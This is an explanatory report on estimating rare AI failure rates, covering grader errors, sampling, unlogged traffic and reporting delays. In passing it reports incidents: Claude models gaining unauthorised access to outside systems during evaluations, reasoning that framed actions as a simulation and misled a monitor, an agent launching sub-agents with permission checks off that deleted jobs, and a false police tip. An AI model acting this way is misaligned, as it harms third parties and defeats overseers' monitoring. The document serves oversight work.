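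Rogan-Gladen lets a developer measure a grader's errors once and reuse the figures for later models, but this reuse can badly distort comparisons between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. Gemma 3 scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen 2.5 on one grader's raw labels, and 33 points lower, with an interval that excluded zero, after the same error rates were applied to both models. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's, and the formula magnified the resulting error.

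PPI++, using separate labels for each model, estimated the direction of the difference correctly but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points. A developer that measured its grader's errors on last year's model should therefore label some of the new model's conversations before comparing the two models.

### Why the corrections fail for rare failures

At one failure per million conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 100 false alarms for every failure that exists. Over 100 million conversations, the two-stage system described earlier would flag about 50 of the 100 failures and 10,000 harmless conversations. The correction has to recover the 50 by subtracting an estimate of the 10,000, so a tiny error in that estimate changes the answer enormously:

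| Assumed false alarms per 10,000 harmless conversations | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 201 |
| 0.90 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 3 |
| 1.00 (correct) | 1 |
| 1.01 | −1 |

To measure the false-alarm rate with a relative standard error of 1%, the developer would need to label about 100 million harmless conversations, enough to observe about 10,000 false alarms. The standard error in the failure rate would still be 2 per million, twice the failure rate itself.

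Prediction-powered inference does no better here. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly contain no failures and would contain one false alarm on average. The basic version gives an estimate of about 0.5 failures per million if the sample contains exactly one false alarm, about 100 if it contains none (which happens 37% of the time), and about −100 if it contains two. The simulations by Chen and colleagues covered only shares from 10% to 90%, so they don't show that the method works for rare harms.

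Epidemiologists had the same problem with a far more common condition. In a 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, 1.5% of the sample tested positive. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* uses a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 81.8% for the test, which would give a corrected share of 1.2%. But the specificity could plausibly have been from 98.8% to 99.8%, which would put the corrected share between 0.4% and 1.6%.

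The survey team's 95% interval was 0.7% to 1.8%. A reanalysis, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), widened it to 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly by allowing the test's accuracy to vary between laboratories. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend estimating the test's error rates together with the prevalence so that the final interval includes the uncertainty in those rates.

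Small validation sets add to the error. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) based the specificity for one dataset on three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

For rare harms, false alarms distort the flagged share much more than missed failures do. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give an approximation for the relative error in an uncorrected share:

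**relative error ≈ false-alarm rate / true share − share of failures missed**

Missed failures can lower the measured failure rate by at most 100%, but there is no such limit on how much false alarms can raise it. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of all flags are false. If the grader also misses 10% of violations, it would overstate the true rate by about 90%. With one failure per million and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, false alarms alone would add about 100 times the true rate, an error of 10,000%.

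Dobi and colleagues run such a system at Pinterest. They start correcting for false alarms once the estimated false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged share. They also don't trust a sudden increase until they have relabelled the same items and experts have checked the most influential ones.

A developer can set an upper limit on the false-alarm rate without labelling anything. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* did this for mass testing in Slovakia by assuming that every positive result might be false. For any test better than chance, the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the share of all results that are positive, apart from sampling error. A grader that flags 1 conversation in 10,000 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most about 1 in 10,000. This limit is useful for choosing a grader, but it doesn't show how many of the flags are real.

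### What human review can fix

People can read the flagged conversations to find out how many are real failures. At two minutes each, reading 10,050 conversations takes about 335 hours. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 50 failures and remove every false alarm from the count.

The reviewers need to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, they add 100 false entries to the 50 real ones. A second reviewer with the same error rate, whose errors were independent of the first's, would reduce those 100 to about one. Shared errors are harder to remove, because two reviewers who misunderstand the policy in the same way will confirm the same harmless conversations.

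When no false alarms remain, the Rogan-Gladen formula reduces to the confirmed share divided by the sensitivity. Fifty confirmed failures imply a total of 100 if the system catches half of all failures, but 1,000 if it catches 5%. Reading the flagged conversations more carefully cannot show which total is right, because the missed failures are in the unflagged conversations, which nobody read.

### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

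To measure a detector's sensitivity directly, a developer needs known failures that it found without the detector. Medical researchers face the same difficulty because, as Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, doctors usually give a confirmatory test only to people who have already tested positive.

Labeling only the conversations that passed a filter can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose the filter passes 60 of 100 failures to a grader, which flags 54 of them. From those labels, the developer would calculate that the grader has a sensitivity of 90%, but the sensitivity of the whole system is 54%.

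Developers also have few known failures to test a detector on. If a detector flags five of ten known failures, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 19% to 81%. Fifty confirmed failures would then imply a total of about 60 to 270, and the range would be wider if it allowed for random variation in the 50.

A developer can estimate the share of failures a grader catches by writing artificial failures or planting them in the traffic, but these may be more obvious than real ones. If the grader catches 90% of the artificial failures but only 50 of 100 real ones, dividing 50 by 0.9 gives an estimate of about 56 real failures.

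*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated judge with human reviewers. A test program generated conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and the judge decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch, the judge caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that the reviewers found (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In another, it passed all 100 conversations, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Pooled across several batches, its catch rate was roughly 18%.

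The judge was better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It usually missed problems that required comparing several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer had not ordered. A test set of single-reply failures would therefore have overstated the judge's sensitivity.

Much of the error arose after the judge had detected a fault. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes describing faults in the cart or the order confirmation. Its scoring scheme had no category for these faults, so it scored 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The scores had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. A developer should therefore measure sensitivity by checking how many known failures enter the final record.

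When two people separately labelled 80 conversations, they disagreed on eight, and in seven of those one person had missed a real defect. Because the human labels used for comparison can miss defects, the gate's true sensitivity could be lower than the study's figures.

### Why a reported rate of zero sets no bound

If a grader flags nothing, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative regardless of how many failures occurred. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reported rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

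Zero flags can limit the failure rate only if we know a minimum for the grader's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches. If a grader flags none of 100 conversations, we can estimate by the rule of three that it would flag at most about 3% of such conversations. If it catches at least 20% of failures, then at most about 15% of conversations contain one. If it might catch only 3%, the limit rises to 100%, which rules nothing out.

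When a low-sensitivity grader flags anything, the flagged share needs a large correction. With a sensitivity of 20% and no false alarms, a flagged share of 10% means a true share of 50%. Zhang and colleagues offer such calculations only as illustrations. They had not measured the specificity, and their sensitivity figures were for recurring problems, not individual conversations. The test program also generated unusually many of the conversations the gate handled worst.

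### When the model's reasoning misleads the monitor

A detector's sensitivity can also depend on what the monitored model writes. In September 2026, Anthropic re-tested its monitors on three real incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. One set of offline monitors, which check records after the event, would have missed one of the three. The model's reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as acceptable. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it.

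Removing the reasoning would not always help. The same monitors would have caught another of the incidents, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and review whatever either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

Other monitors did better. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and that the cybersecurity classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents. But three incidents are far too few to measure sensitivity, because catching two of three is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 9% to 99%.

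### Sampling conversations by risk

People have to read some unflagged conversations to find failures that the detector missed. A uniform random sample is inefficient because almost all of it is harmless. Risk-weighted sampling selects suspicious conversations more often, then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

Suppose there are 100 failures in a million conversations and reviewers can read 10,000. A classifier that needs little compute gives 10,000 conversations a high risk score, and these contain 80 of the failures. The other 990,000 contain the remaining 20.

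1. Reviewers draw 5,000 conversations at random from each group. A high-risk conversation has a 1 in 2 chance of selection, and a low-risk one has a 1 in 198 chance.
2. They label every selected conversation without regard to its score. On average, they find 40 failures in the high-risk group and 0.1 in the low-risk group.
3. They divide each failure by its chance of selection, so a high-risk failure counts as 2 and a low-risk failure as 198.
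4. They add up the results. The average total is 40 × 2 + 0.1 × 198, or about 100, which is correct.

A uniform sample of 10,000 would contain one failure on average, and the estimated total would have a standard deviation of about 100. Risk-weighted sampling reduces the standard deviation to about 63. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group. In nine audits out of ten, the reviewers find no failures in that group and estimate a total of about 80. In most of the others, they find one and estimate nearly 280.

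Sampling too heavily from high scores therefore makes the estimate less precise. If reviewers took only 1,000 conversations from the high-risk group and 9,000 from the other, the standard deviation would fall further, to about 54. Dobi and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation. Multiplying each item's chance of selection by its risk score made the intervals 46% narrower than ignoring the score, but using the fourth power of the score made them 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

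At Pinterest, an item's chance of being sampled depends on its views multiplied by its risk score. A small constant added to the score gives every viewed item some chance of selection. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores less accurate in a simulation, the intervals around the estimates widened by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) shows that combining separate risk groups with weighted sampling can give smaller errors than either technique alone.

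Developers can use the same audit to estimate the grader's sensitivity if they apply the same weights. Suppose the grader flags 90% of the high-risk failures and none of the low-risk ones, so its true sensitivity is 72%. Nine out of ten audits will find no low-risk failures, and the estimate from those audits will still be about 90%. The audit is unbiased over many repetitions, but a developer usually has only one audit.

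The problem is worse for rarer failures. If 20 failures with low risk scores are among nearly 100 million conversations, a sample of 5,000 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any of them. Williams and colleagues suggest similarly skewed sampling to find very rare failures before release. Whether used then or after deployment, such sampling works well only for failures that get high risk scores.

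## Traffic that no one can review or that no one does

Random audits and risk-weighted samples both need conversations that the developer has kept and is allowed to read. Much use leaves no such record, because the developer doesn't log the conversation or a contract bars staff from reading it. Other conversations are stored, but no person or program ever reviews them.

### What one study left out

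Williams and colleagues documented these gaps for their forecasts of ChatGPT's failure rates. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and they excluded several kinds of use. The second column of the table is guesswork and does not come from the study.

| Excluded use | Failures that might be more common there |
|---|---|
| Users who do not share their data | Bad advice on subjects that people keep private |
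| Temporary Chats | Harmful answers to requests the user wants no record of |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Errors in confidential business documents |
| The API, through which other companies' software uses the model | Errors in automated work that no person reads |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Deleted files and other damaging actions |
| OpenAI's own employees | Misuse of access to internal systems |
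| Conversations with attached files | Obedience to instructions hidden in a document |

Only the last exclusion was technical, due to a limitation of the team's software. Williams and colleagues describe their rates as most representative of the "filtered slice" that remained. Both the forecasts and the production rates came from this slice, so their agreement isn't evidence about the excluded traffic. The team did test its method on one excluded kind of use by replaying about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees. Misbehaviour was about as common in replays with the original model as in the real sessions. However, the sample included only sessions for which the team had the full state of the code.

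Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have even less data. Once a copy runs on someone else's computers, the developer can't see the conversations or count them. Users can also retrain the copy to refuse fewer requests, and the original model's failure rate then no longer applies to it.

### What contracts allow a developer to keep

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These logs may contain prompts and responses. Customers can keep their content out of the logs if OpenAI approves, but they then become responsible for making sure their own users follow the rules. This exclusion has exceptions, such as images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

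According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not keep the content of API conversations by default, except for those with "Covered Models", its most capable models, which include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These models require 30 days of retention unless Anthropic has agreed to another arrangement. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and applied even to customers with zero-retention agreements.

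Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Even when logs are retained, Anthropic's staff cannot read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation in limited cases, such as after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof record is kept of each access. When customers use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, the logs stay with the cloud provider.

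Many customers have good reasons to refuse data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes rules that restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Adding a company that stores such data can require notifying every client and updating contracts. A stored log can also leak or become evidence in a lawsuit. Individuals also have reasons to want privacy, since they ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and some would not ask if they expected a stranger to read the conversation.

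Both companies are trying to monitor traffic without reading it. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search the logs for misuse and send any flags to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

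These systems may be good at stopping attacks, but they are a poor source of failure counts. In the earlier two-stage screening example, the detector raised about 200 false alarms for every real failure it caught. A developer who receives flags without the conversations can't tell the real failures from the false alarms.

### Reading logs through summaries

Researchers can study what is in the logs without seeing any conversation. Anthropic's tool for this is Anthropic Insights, the successor to a 2024 system called Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the process:

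1. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each, such as what task the user is working on.
2. The system tallies multiple-choice and numerical answers, and groups similar free-text answers into clusters.
3. Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
4. The system drops any cluster with fewer than a minimum number of conversations or accounts.

Researchers receive only the descriptions and counts. In a 2026 pilot, groups at Stanford and Oxford each queried about 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, queried about 250,000 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The groups chose their own questions and could publish unflattering findings. The sample had no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so, like OpenAI's study, it missed much business use. Anthropic also removed or redacted clusters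 that covered about 3% to 4% of the conversations, in some cases because they described how users had got around its safeguards.

The minimum cluster size protects people because members of a small group can be identifiable. In Anthropic's example, narrowing a cluster to twenty real people matters little if they like swimming, but much more if they want advice on ending a relationship. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. However, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially.

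The same rule hides rare failures. If the minimum is 50 conversations, a failure would have to occur about once in 5,000 conversations to reach it in a sample of 250,000. A failure that occurs once per million would appear 0.25 times on average, and the sample would have a 78% chance of containing none. The researchers would need a sample of 50 million to expect 50 cases. Even then, the cluster would disappear if most of the cases came from a few accounts. Claude might also group the failures with something more common, such as chemistry homework.

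Asking a yes-or-no question about the failure doesn't fully solve this, because the system also suppresses small categories. Researchers can sometimes recover their counts by subtraction. If 249,994 of 250,000 answers are "no", the other six must be "yes". Anthropic considers this a privacy harm only if it exposes a person or organisation.

Clustering only the conversations that a separate classifier has flagged is more promising, because the sample then contains many more failures. For questions about harm, Anthropic recommends either this or including a "nothing notable" option, because Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires it to name one.

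Differential privacy adds random noise to a published count so that the count reveals very little about whether any one person is included. The noise often follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. If each person can add at most one failure and ε is 1, a true count of 6 will be published as a number between 3 and 9 about 95% of the time. If ε is 0.1, the range is −24 to 36. The same noise would hardly affect a count of 6,000.

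### Internal use that nobody checks

A developer has the most freedom to monitor its own staff's use of its models, but it may still check only part of that use. The table shows the coverage of Anthropic's internal monitors as of July 2026, taken from the company's August 2026 risk report as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The monitors cover most internal users, and the one in the first two rows reads only the model's output.

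| Internal use | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an additional check | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Random sampling is much less of a problem than excluding traffic altogether. If a monitor checks a random 0.2% of some traffic, the estimated number of failures is right on average but very imprecise. If 100 failures occurred in that traffic, the monitor would have an 82% chance of checking none of them. With about 1,500 failures, it would have a 95% chance of checking at least one.

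Traffic without logs is worse, because nobody can review it later. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the incident because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If the agents had also done something less conspicuous, it would probably have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

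### The 133 million exchanges

The same risk report disclosed a much larger gap, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors held around 133 million exchanges with Claude on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. The classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled the recording of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer.

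For 11 months, the recording probability on these platforms was therefore zero, so an empty record was no evidence of safety. The lack of flags could have been a warning, because a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would have raised about 13,300 flags even if every exchange had been harmless. A developer can check for this kind of fault by regularly sending known harmful test messages through every channel and confirming that they appear in the record.

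Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output to test a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations that could have both good and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

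By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 133 million exchanges puts the rate below about one in 44 million if the search would have caught every case, or below about one in 9 million if it would have caught only one in five. Neither limit covers misuse disguised as red-teaming, and Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time.

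Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February 2026, did not cover these platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", and now thinks other such gaps are more likely.

### How much the unseen traffic could change the answer

Suppose a developer can review a share v of its traffic and estimates a failure rate of r there, after correcting for missed failures. If the rest of the traffic fails k times as often, then

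**overall failure rate = (v + (1 − v) × k) × r**

In the running example, the developer can review 60% of the traffic and estimates that r is about 0.29 per million. The overall rate is then (0.6 + 0.4k)r.

| k | Overall rate as a multiple of r | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 12 |

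The developer's forecast of 1 failure per million would be exactly right if k were 7.25. This break-even value is more useful than a single corrected rate because people who disagree about the hidden traffic can still discuss whether a factor of 7 is plausible. The value is uncertain because it is based on six recorded failures, and the 95% interval for r gives a range of about 2.5 to 22.

Assuming nothing about k is safer, but it gives a range too wide to be useful for rare failures. Anywhere from none to all of the hidden conversations could be failures, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.17 to about 400,000 per million. The width of this range always equals the hidden share of traffic, so even if only 1% were hidden, the upper limit would be about 10,000 per million.

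The same method works well for common events. If 95% of traffic is visible and users dislike 30% of the answers in it, they must dislike between 28.5% and 33.5% of all answers. For rare failures, only the lower limit is informative.

### Evidence that could limit k

**The mix of tasks** can explain part of the difference between visible and hidden traffic. A developer may have usage statistics even where it has no transcripts. For example, under its zero-retention terms, Anthropic may still keep these statistics from Claude Code if the customer has turned on metrics logging.

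Suppose chats fail 0.1 times per million and agent tasks 2 times per million. If visible traffic is 90% chats and 10% agent tasks, its failure rate is 0.29 per million. If hidden traffic is 40% chats and 60% agent tasks, its rate is 1.24 per million, so k is about 4.3. This assumes that chats and agent tasks each fail at the same rate in hidden traffic as in visible traffic.

A change in retention rules can let a developer review traffic it could not review before. After June 2026, Anthropic could in principle have compared customers who had just given up zero retention with those who had never had it. But the comparison would have left out customers who refused to switch, and they may have the most sensitive work. Anthropic has also restored zero retention on Fable 5 for eligible customers until its new safeguards are ready.

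Detectors that run on both kinds of traffic are another source of evidence. OpenAI already applies automated checks to individual interactions under zero retention. But if a detector catches half of all failures and wrongly flags 100 harmless conversations per million, its flag rates will reveal little about k. If the true failure rates were 1 per million in visible traffic and 10 per million in hidden traffic, it would flag 100.5 per million in visible traffic and 105 in hidden traffic, a difference of about 4% for a tenfold difference in failures.

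**Customers' own counts** would avoid this problem. A bank that reviews its own flags could report its confirmed failures and total conversations without revealing their content. If customers with 10 million hidden conversations confirmed no failures, and their detectors caught half of all failures, the hidden rate would be below about 0.6 per million by the rule of three. In the running example, k would then be at most about 2, if those customers were typical and r were exact.

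We can learn little from this evidence about people who choose a hidden channel because they intend harm. Someone who wants instructions for a poison gas has a reason to use a temporary chat or an open-weight model, while someone whose files an agent might delete by accident does not. So k could be large for deliberate misuse and close to 1 for accidents, and a developer should estimate it separately for each.

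## Delays between a failure and its appearance in the count

Even a failure in traffic that the developer can review takes time to reach the record. The running example simplified this by assuming that 70% of the failures the detector caught were in the record by the cut-off date. In practice, the share depends on how long ago the failures happened, so it is high for January's failures and low for last week's.

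### Where the time goes

| Delay | What can make it long |
|---|---|
| From output to harm | Faulty code runs well until someone gives it an unusual input |
| From harm to discovery | Nobody reads the log, or the victim doesn't know that an AI model was involved |
| From discovery to report | The company investigates, consults lawyers or waits for its next scheduled publication |
| From report to entry in a database | Editors have a backlog, or need time to confirm the case |

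Some counts avoid some of these delays. If a failure is defined only by what the model wrote, a grader that reads the reply the same night can count the failure without waiting for any harm. Counts from a public database are usually subject to all four delays.

Publication schedules alone can add months to the delay. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so a finding held for the next report would wait between six weeks and three months on average. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to publish more often.

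### The false police tip

Anthropic's report gives unusually complete dates for one failure. It occurred in testing rather than customer use, when the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the tip form with a false claim to have seen someone near the scene. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

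| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

These dates come from ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), which takes the discovery date from a police statement. Discovery took 72 of the 83 days, so faster reporting would have saved little time. The police could have noticed the tip sooner, but it was marked as spam in their records and never reached an investigator. They looked for it only after Anthropic told them about it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

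As of September 30, only Anthropic could have included this failure in a count for July to September. If the same thing had happened in customer traffic with logs kept for 30 days, the log would have been gone by day 72, and the only remaining trace might have been in a police spam folder.

### Lags in the AI Incident Database

Public databases can add much older cases. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, which Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists with the date of each incident. Of the first 122 entries, 119 have a date:

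| When the incident happened | Entries |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 41 |
| January to April 2026 | 31 |
| 2025 | 37 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 10 |

About two-thirds of these incidents happened before the period in which they entered the database. The oldest, a scam that used a deepfake of the British financial journalist Martin Lewis, is dated January 1, 2020. Several incidents involving AI agents came to light near the end of July, too late to be included in the roundup.

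Anyone who counts incidents by year should therefore expect old totals to grow. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's figures for past years keep changing. Stanford HAI reported 362 incidents for 2025. If that figure counts incidents by the date they occurred, adding the 37 entries in the table would raise it by about 10%.

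The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page lists a "Reporting Lag" chart, which shows the time between an incident and the first published report about it. The chart leaves out the time between that report and the database entry. If a local newspaper covered an incident one week after it happened and an editor added it to the database two years later, the chart would show a lag of one week.

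The choice of incident date also affects the measured lag. According to the AI Incident Database's editorial guide, editors use the date of the event if they know it, then the date of the first harm, then the date of a legal filing or first report, and a publication date only as a last resort. An incident with a publication date would have a lag of zero or close to it, however long the true delay was, which biases the average lag downwards.

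Some databases give entries dates that don't match when the events happened. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1, although it covers break-ins between April and July. An analyst who plotted incidents by entry date would put all of these break-ins in September.

### Right truncation and the basic correction

Right truncation occurs when recent failures are missing from the data because their reports have not yet arrived. It makes almost any count by date of failure seem to fall towards the present.

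Suppose that N failures from a given month will eventually enter the record, and that a share F of them arrive within the time that has passed so far. Then

**expected count so far = N × F**

and dividing both sides by F gives the correction:

**estimated eventual count = count so far / F**

In a hypothetical example, a developer counts its recorded failures at the end of March and finds 9 from January, 7 from February and 4 from March. It knows from experience that 40% of records arrive by the end of the month in which the failure happened, 70% by the end of the next month and 90% by the end of the month after.

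| Month of failure | Count so far | Share arrived | Estimated eventual count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 4.6 to 19 |
| February | 7 | 0.7 | 10 | 4.0 to 21 |
| March | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 2.7 to 26 |

Late reports alone would be expected to produce the whole apparent fall in failures, which was more than half in two months. Each interval is the Poisson interval for that month's count, divided by the share of the month's reports that had arrived. March's is the widest because it rests on only four records. If the developer assumes that the rate was constant, it can pool the months. That gives 20 records over the equivalent of two fully reported months (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4), or 10 a month, with an interval of 6.1 to 15.

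The estimates still leave out failures that never enter the record.

This calculation also shows how to get a figure like the 70% in the running example. With equal traffic in each month, an average of 67% of the reports have arrived. If traffic grew from 20 million conversations in January to 30 million in February and 50 million in March, the average would be 59%, because more of the failures would be recent. A fast-growing product therefore has a less complete record than one with steady traffic, even if each report takes just as long to arrive.

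### Estimating the delays

The developer in the example already knew the arrival shares. Developers usually have to estimate them from the same incomplete record, and averaging the delays seen so far underestimates the true average delay. A failure that happened a week ago can be in the record only if its report took a week or less, so recent failures contribute short delays and no long ones.

The standard tool for avoiding this is a reporting triangle, a table that sorts records by when the failure happened and how long it took to arrive. Here is an invented one for the end of April, for a developer with more failures than in the last example:

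| Month of failure | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| February | 10 | 5 | 3 | not yet known | 18 |
| March | 7 | 7 | not yet known | not yet known | 14 |
| April | 6 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known | 6 |

The trick is to work backwards from the longest delay, and at each step to use only the months that are old enough to provide evidence about it:

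1. Only January's failures have had three months to arrive. Of the 20, 18 arrived within two months, or 90%.
2. January and February together had 36 failures that arrived within two months. Of these, 29 arrived within one month, or 81%. Multiplying by 90% gives 72.5% of all failures.
3. January, February and March had 43 failures that arrived within one month. Of these, 25 arrived in the same month, or 58%. Multiplying by 72.5% gives 42%.

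Dividing each month's total by its share gives 20 failures for January, 20 for February, about 19 for March and about 14 for April. The raw totals fell by 70% from January to April, while the corrected totals fell by 29%. April's figure is based on so few records that even the 29% fall could be chance.

Of all 58 records, 31 (53%) arrived in the same month. If the developer had used that share, it would have estimated 11 failures for April instead of 14.

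Jerald Lawless set out the statistics of correcting for reporting delays in *Adjustments for reporting delays and the prediction of occurred but not reported events* (1994). The main step is to calculate the probability of each observed delay, given that it was short enough for the event to be in the data. Insurers use the same arithmetic, called the chain ladder, to estimate how much they owe for accidents that nobody has yet reported.

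### The delays that a young record cannot contain

Step 1 assumed that every failure appears in the count within three months. The triangle provides no evidence for this because its oldest failures are only a few months old. If a fifth of all failures took longer to appear, the triangle would look the same, but every corrected total would be too low, and January's 20 would eventually become 25.

As with under-reporting in general, if a constant share of reports arrives very late, comparisons between months are little affected. But a forecast such as "100 failures in the first quarter" is for a total, so a developer who ignores the late reports will tend to conclude that the forecast was too high.

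Even the longest delays in a triangle are hard to estimate, because their estimates are based on the fewest failures. In the example, the 90% in step 1 comes from January alone. The 95% interval for the share of failures that take a full three months to appear in the count is about 1% to 32%, and that uncertainty alone moves April's estimate between 13 and 19.

Data from older products might help estimate these delays, though more data from the same few months won't. If the developer's previous model has been out for two years, its record will show how many failures took longer than three months to appear. The developer then has to assume that the new model's failures surface at the same speed, which is doubtful if the new model is mostly an agent that writes code and the old one was mostly a chatbot.

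A simpler solution is for the developer to predict only how many of the first quarter's failures will be recorded within 90 days of happening. It can test this forecast 90 days after the quarter ends without knowing about later reports, and it can compare models fairly by giving each the same 90 days. The disadvantage is that failures recorded after 90 days are never counted. The window would barely have included the police tip, and it would have missed another case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January 2026 break-in that the company found only in August.

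### Nowcasting

Nowcasting means estimating how many events have already occurred, including those not yet reported. A simple nowcast divides the number of records received so far by the share expected to have arrived by then, but it is unstable for the most recent period. If only 5% of records arrive in the first few days, a single record raises the estimate from zero to 20.

Bayesian nowcasting makes the estimate steadier by also using what the developer knew before it saw the latest count. In the usual model,

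**expected records from month t with delay d = λₜ × p_d**

where λₜ is the expected number of failures from month t that will ever be recorded and p_d is the share of records with delay d. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for each unknown, usually one in which neighbouring months have similar values of λ. The data in the triangle then narrow these distributions, and the result is a range of plausible totals for each month.

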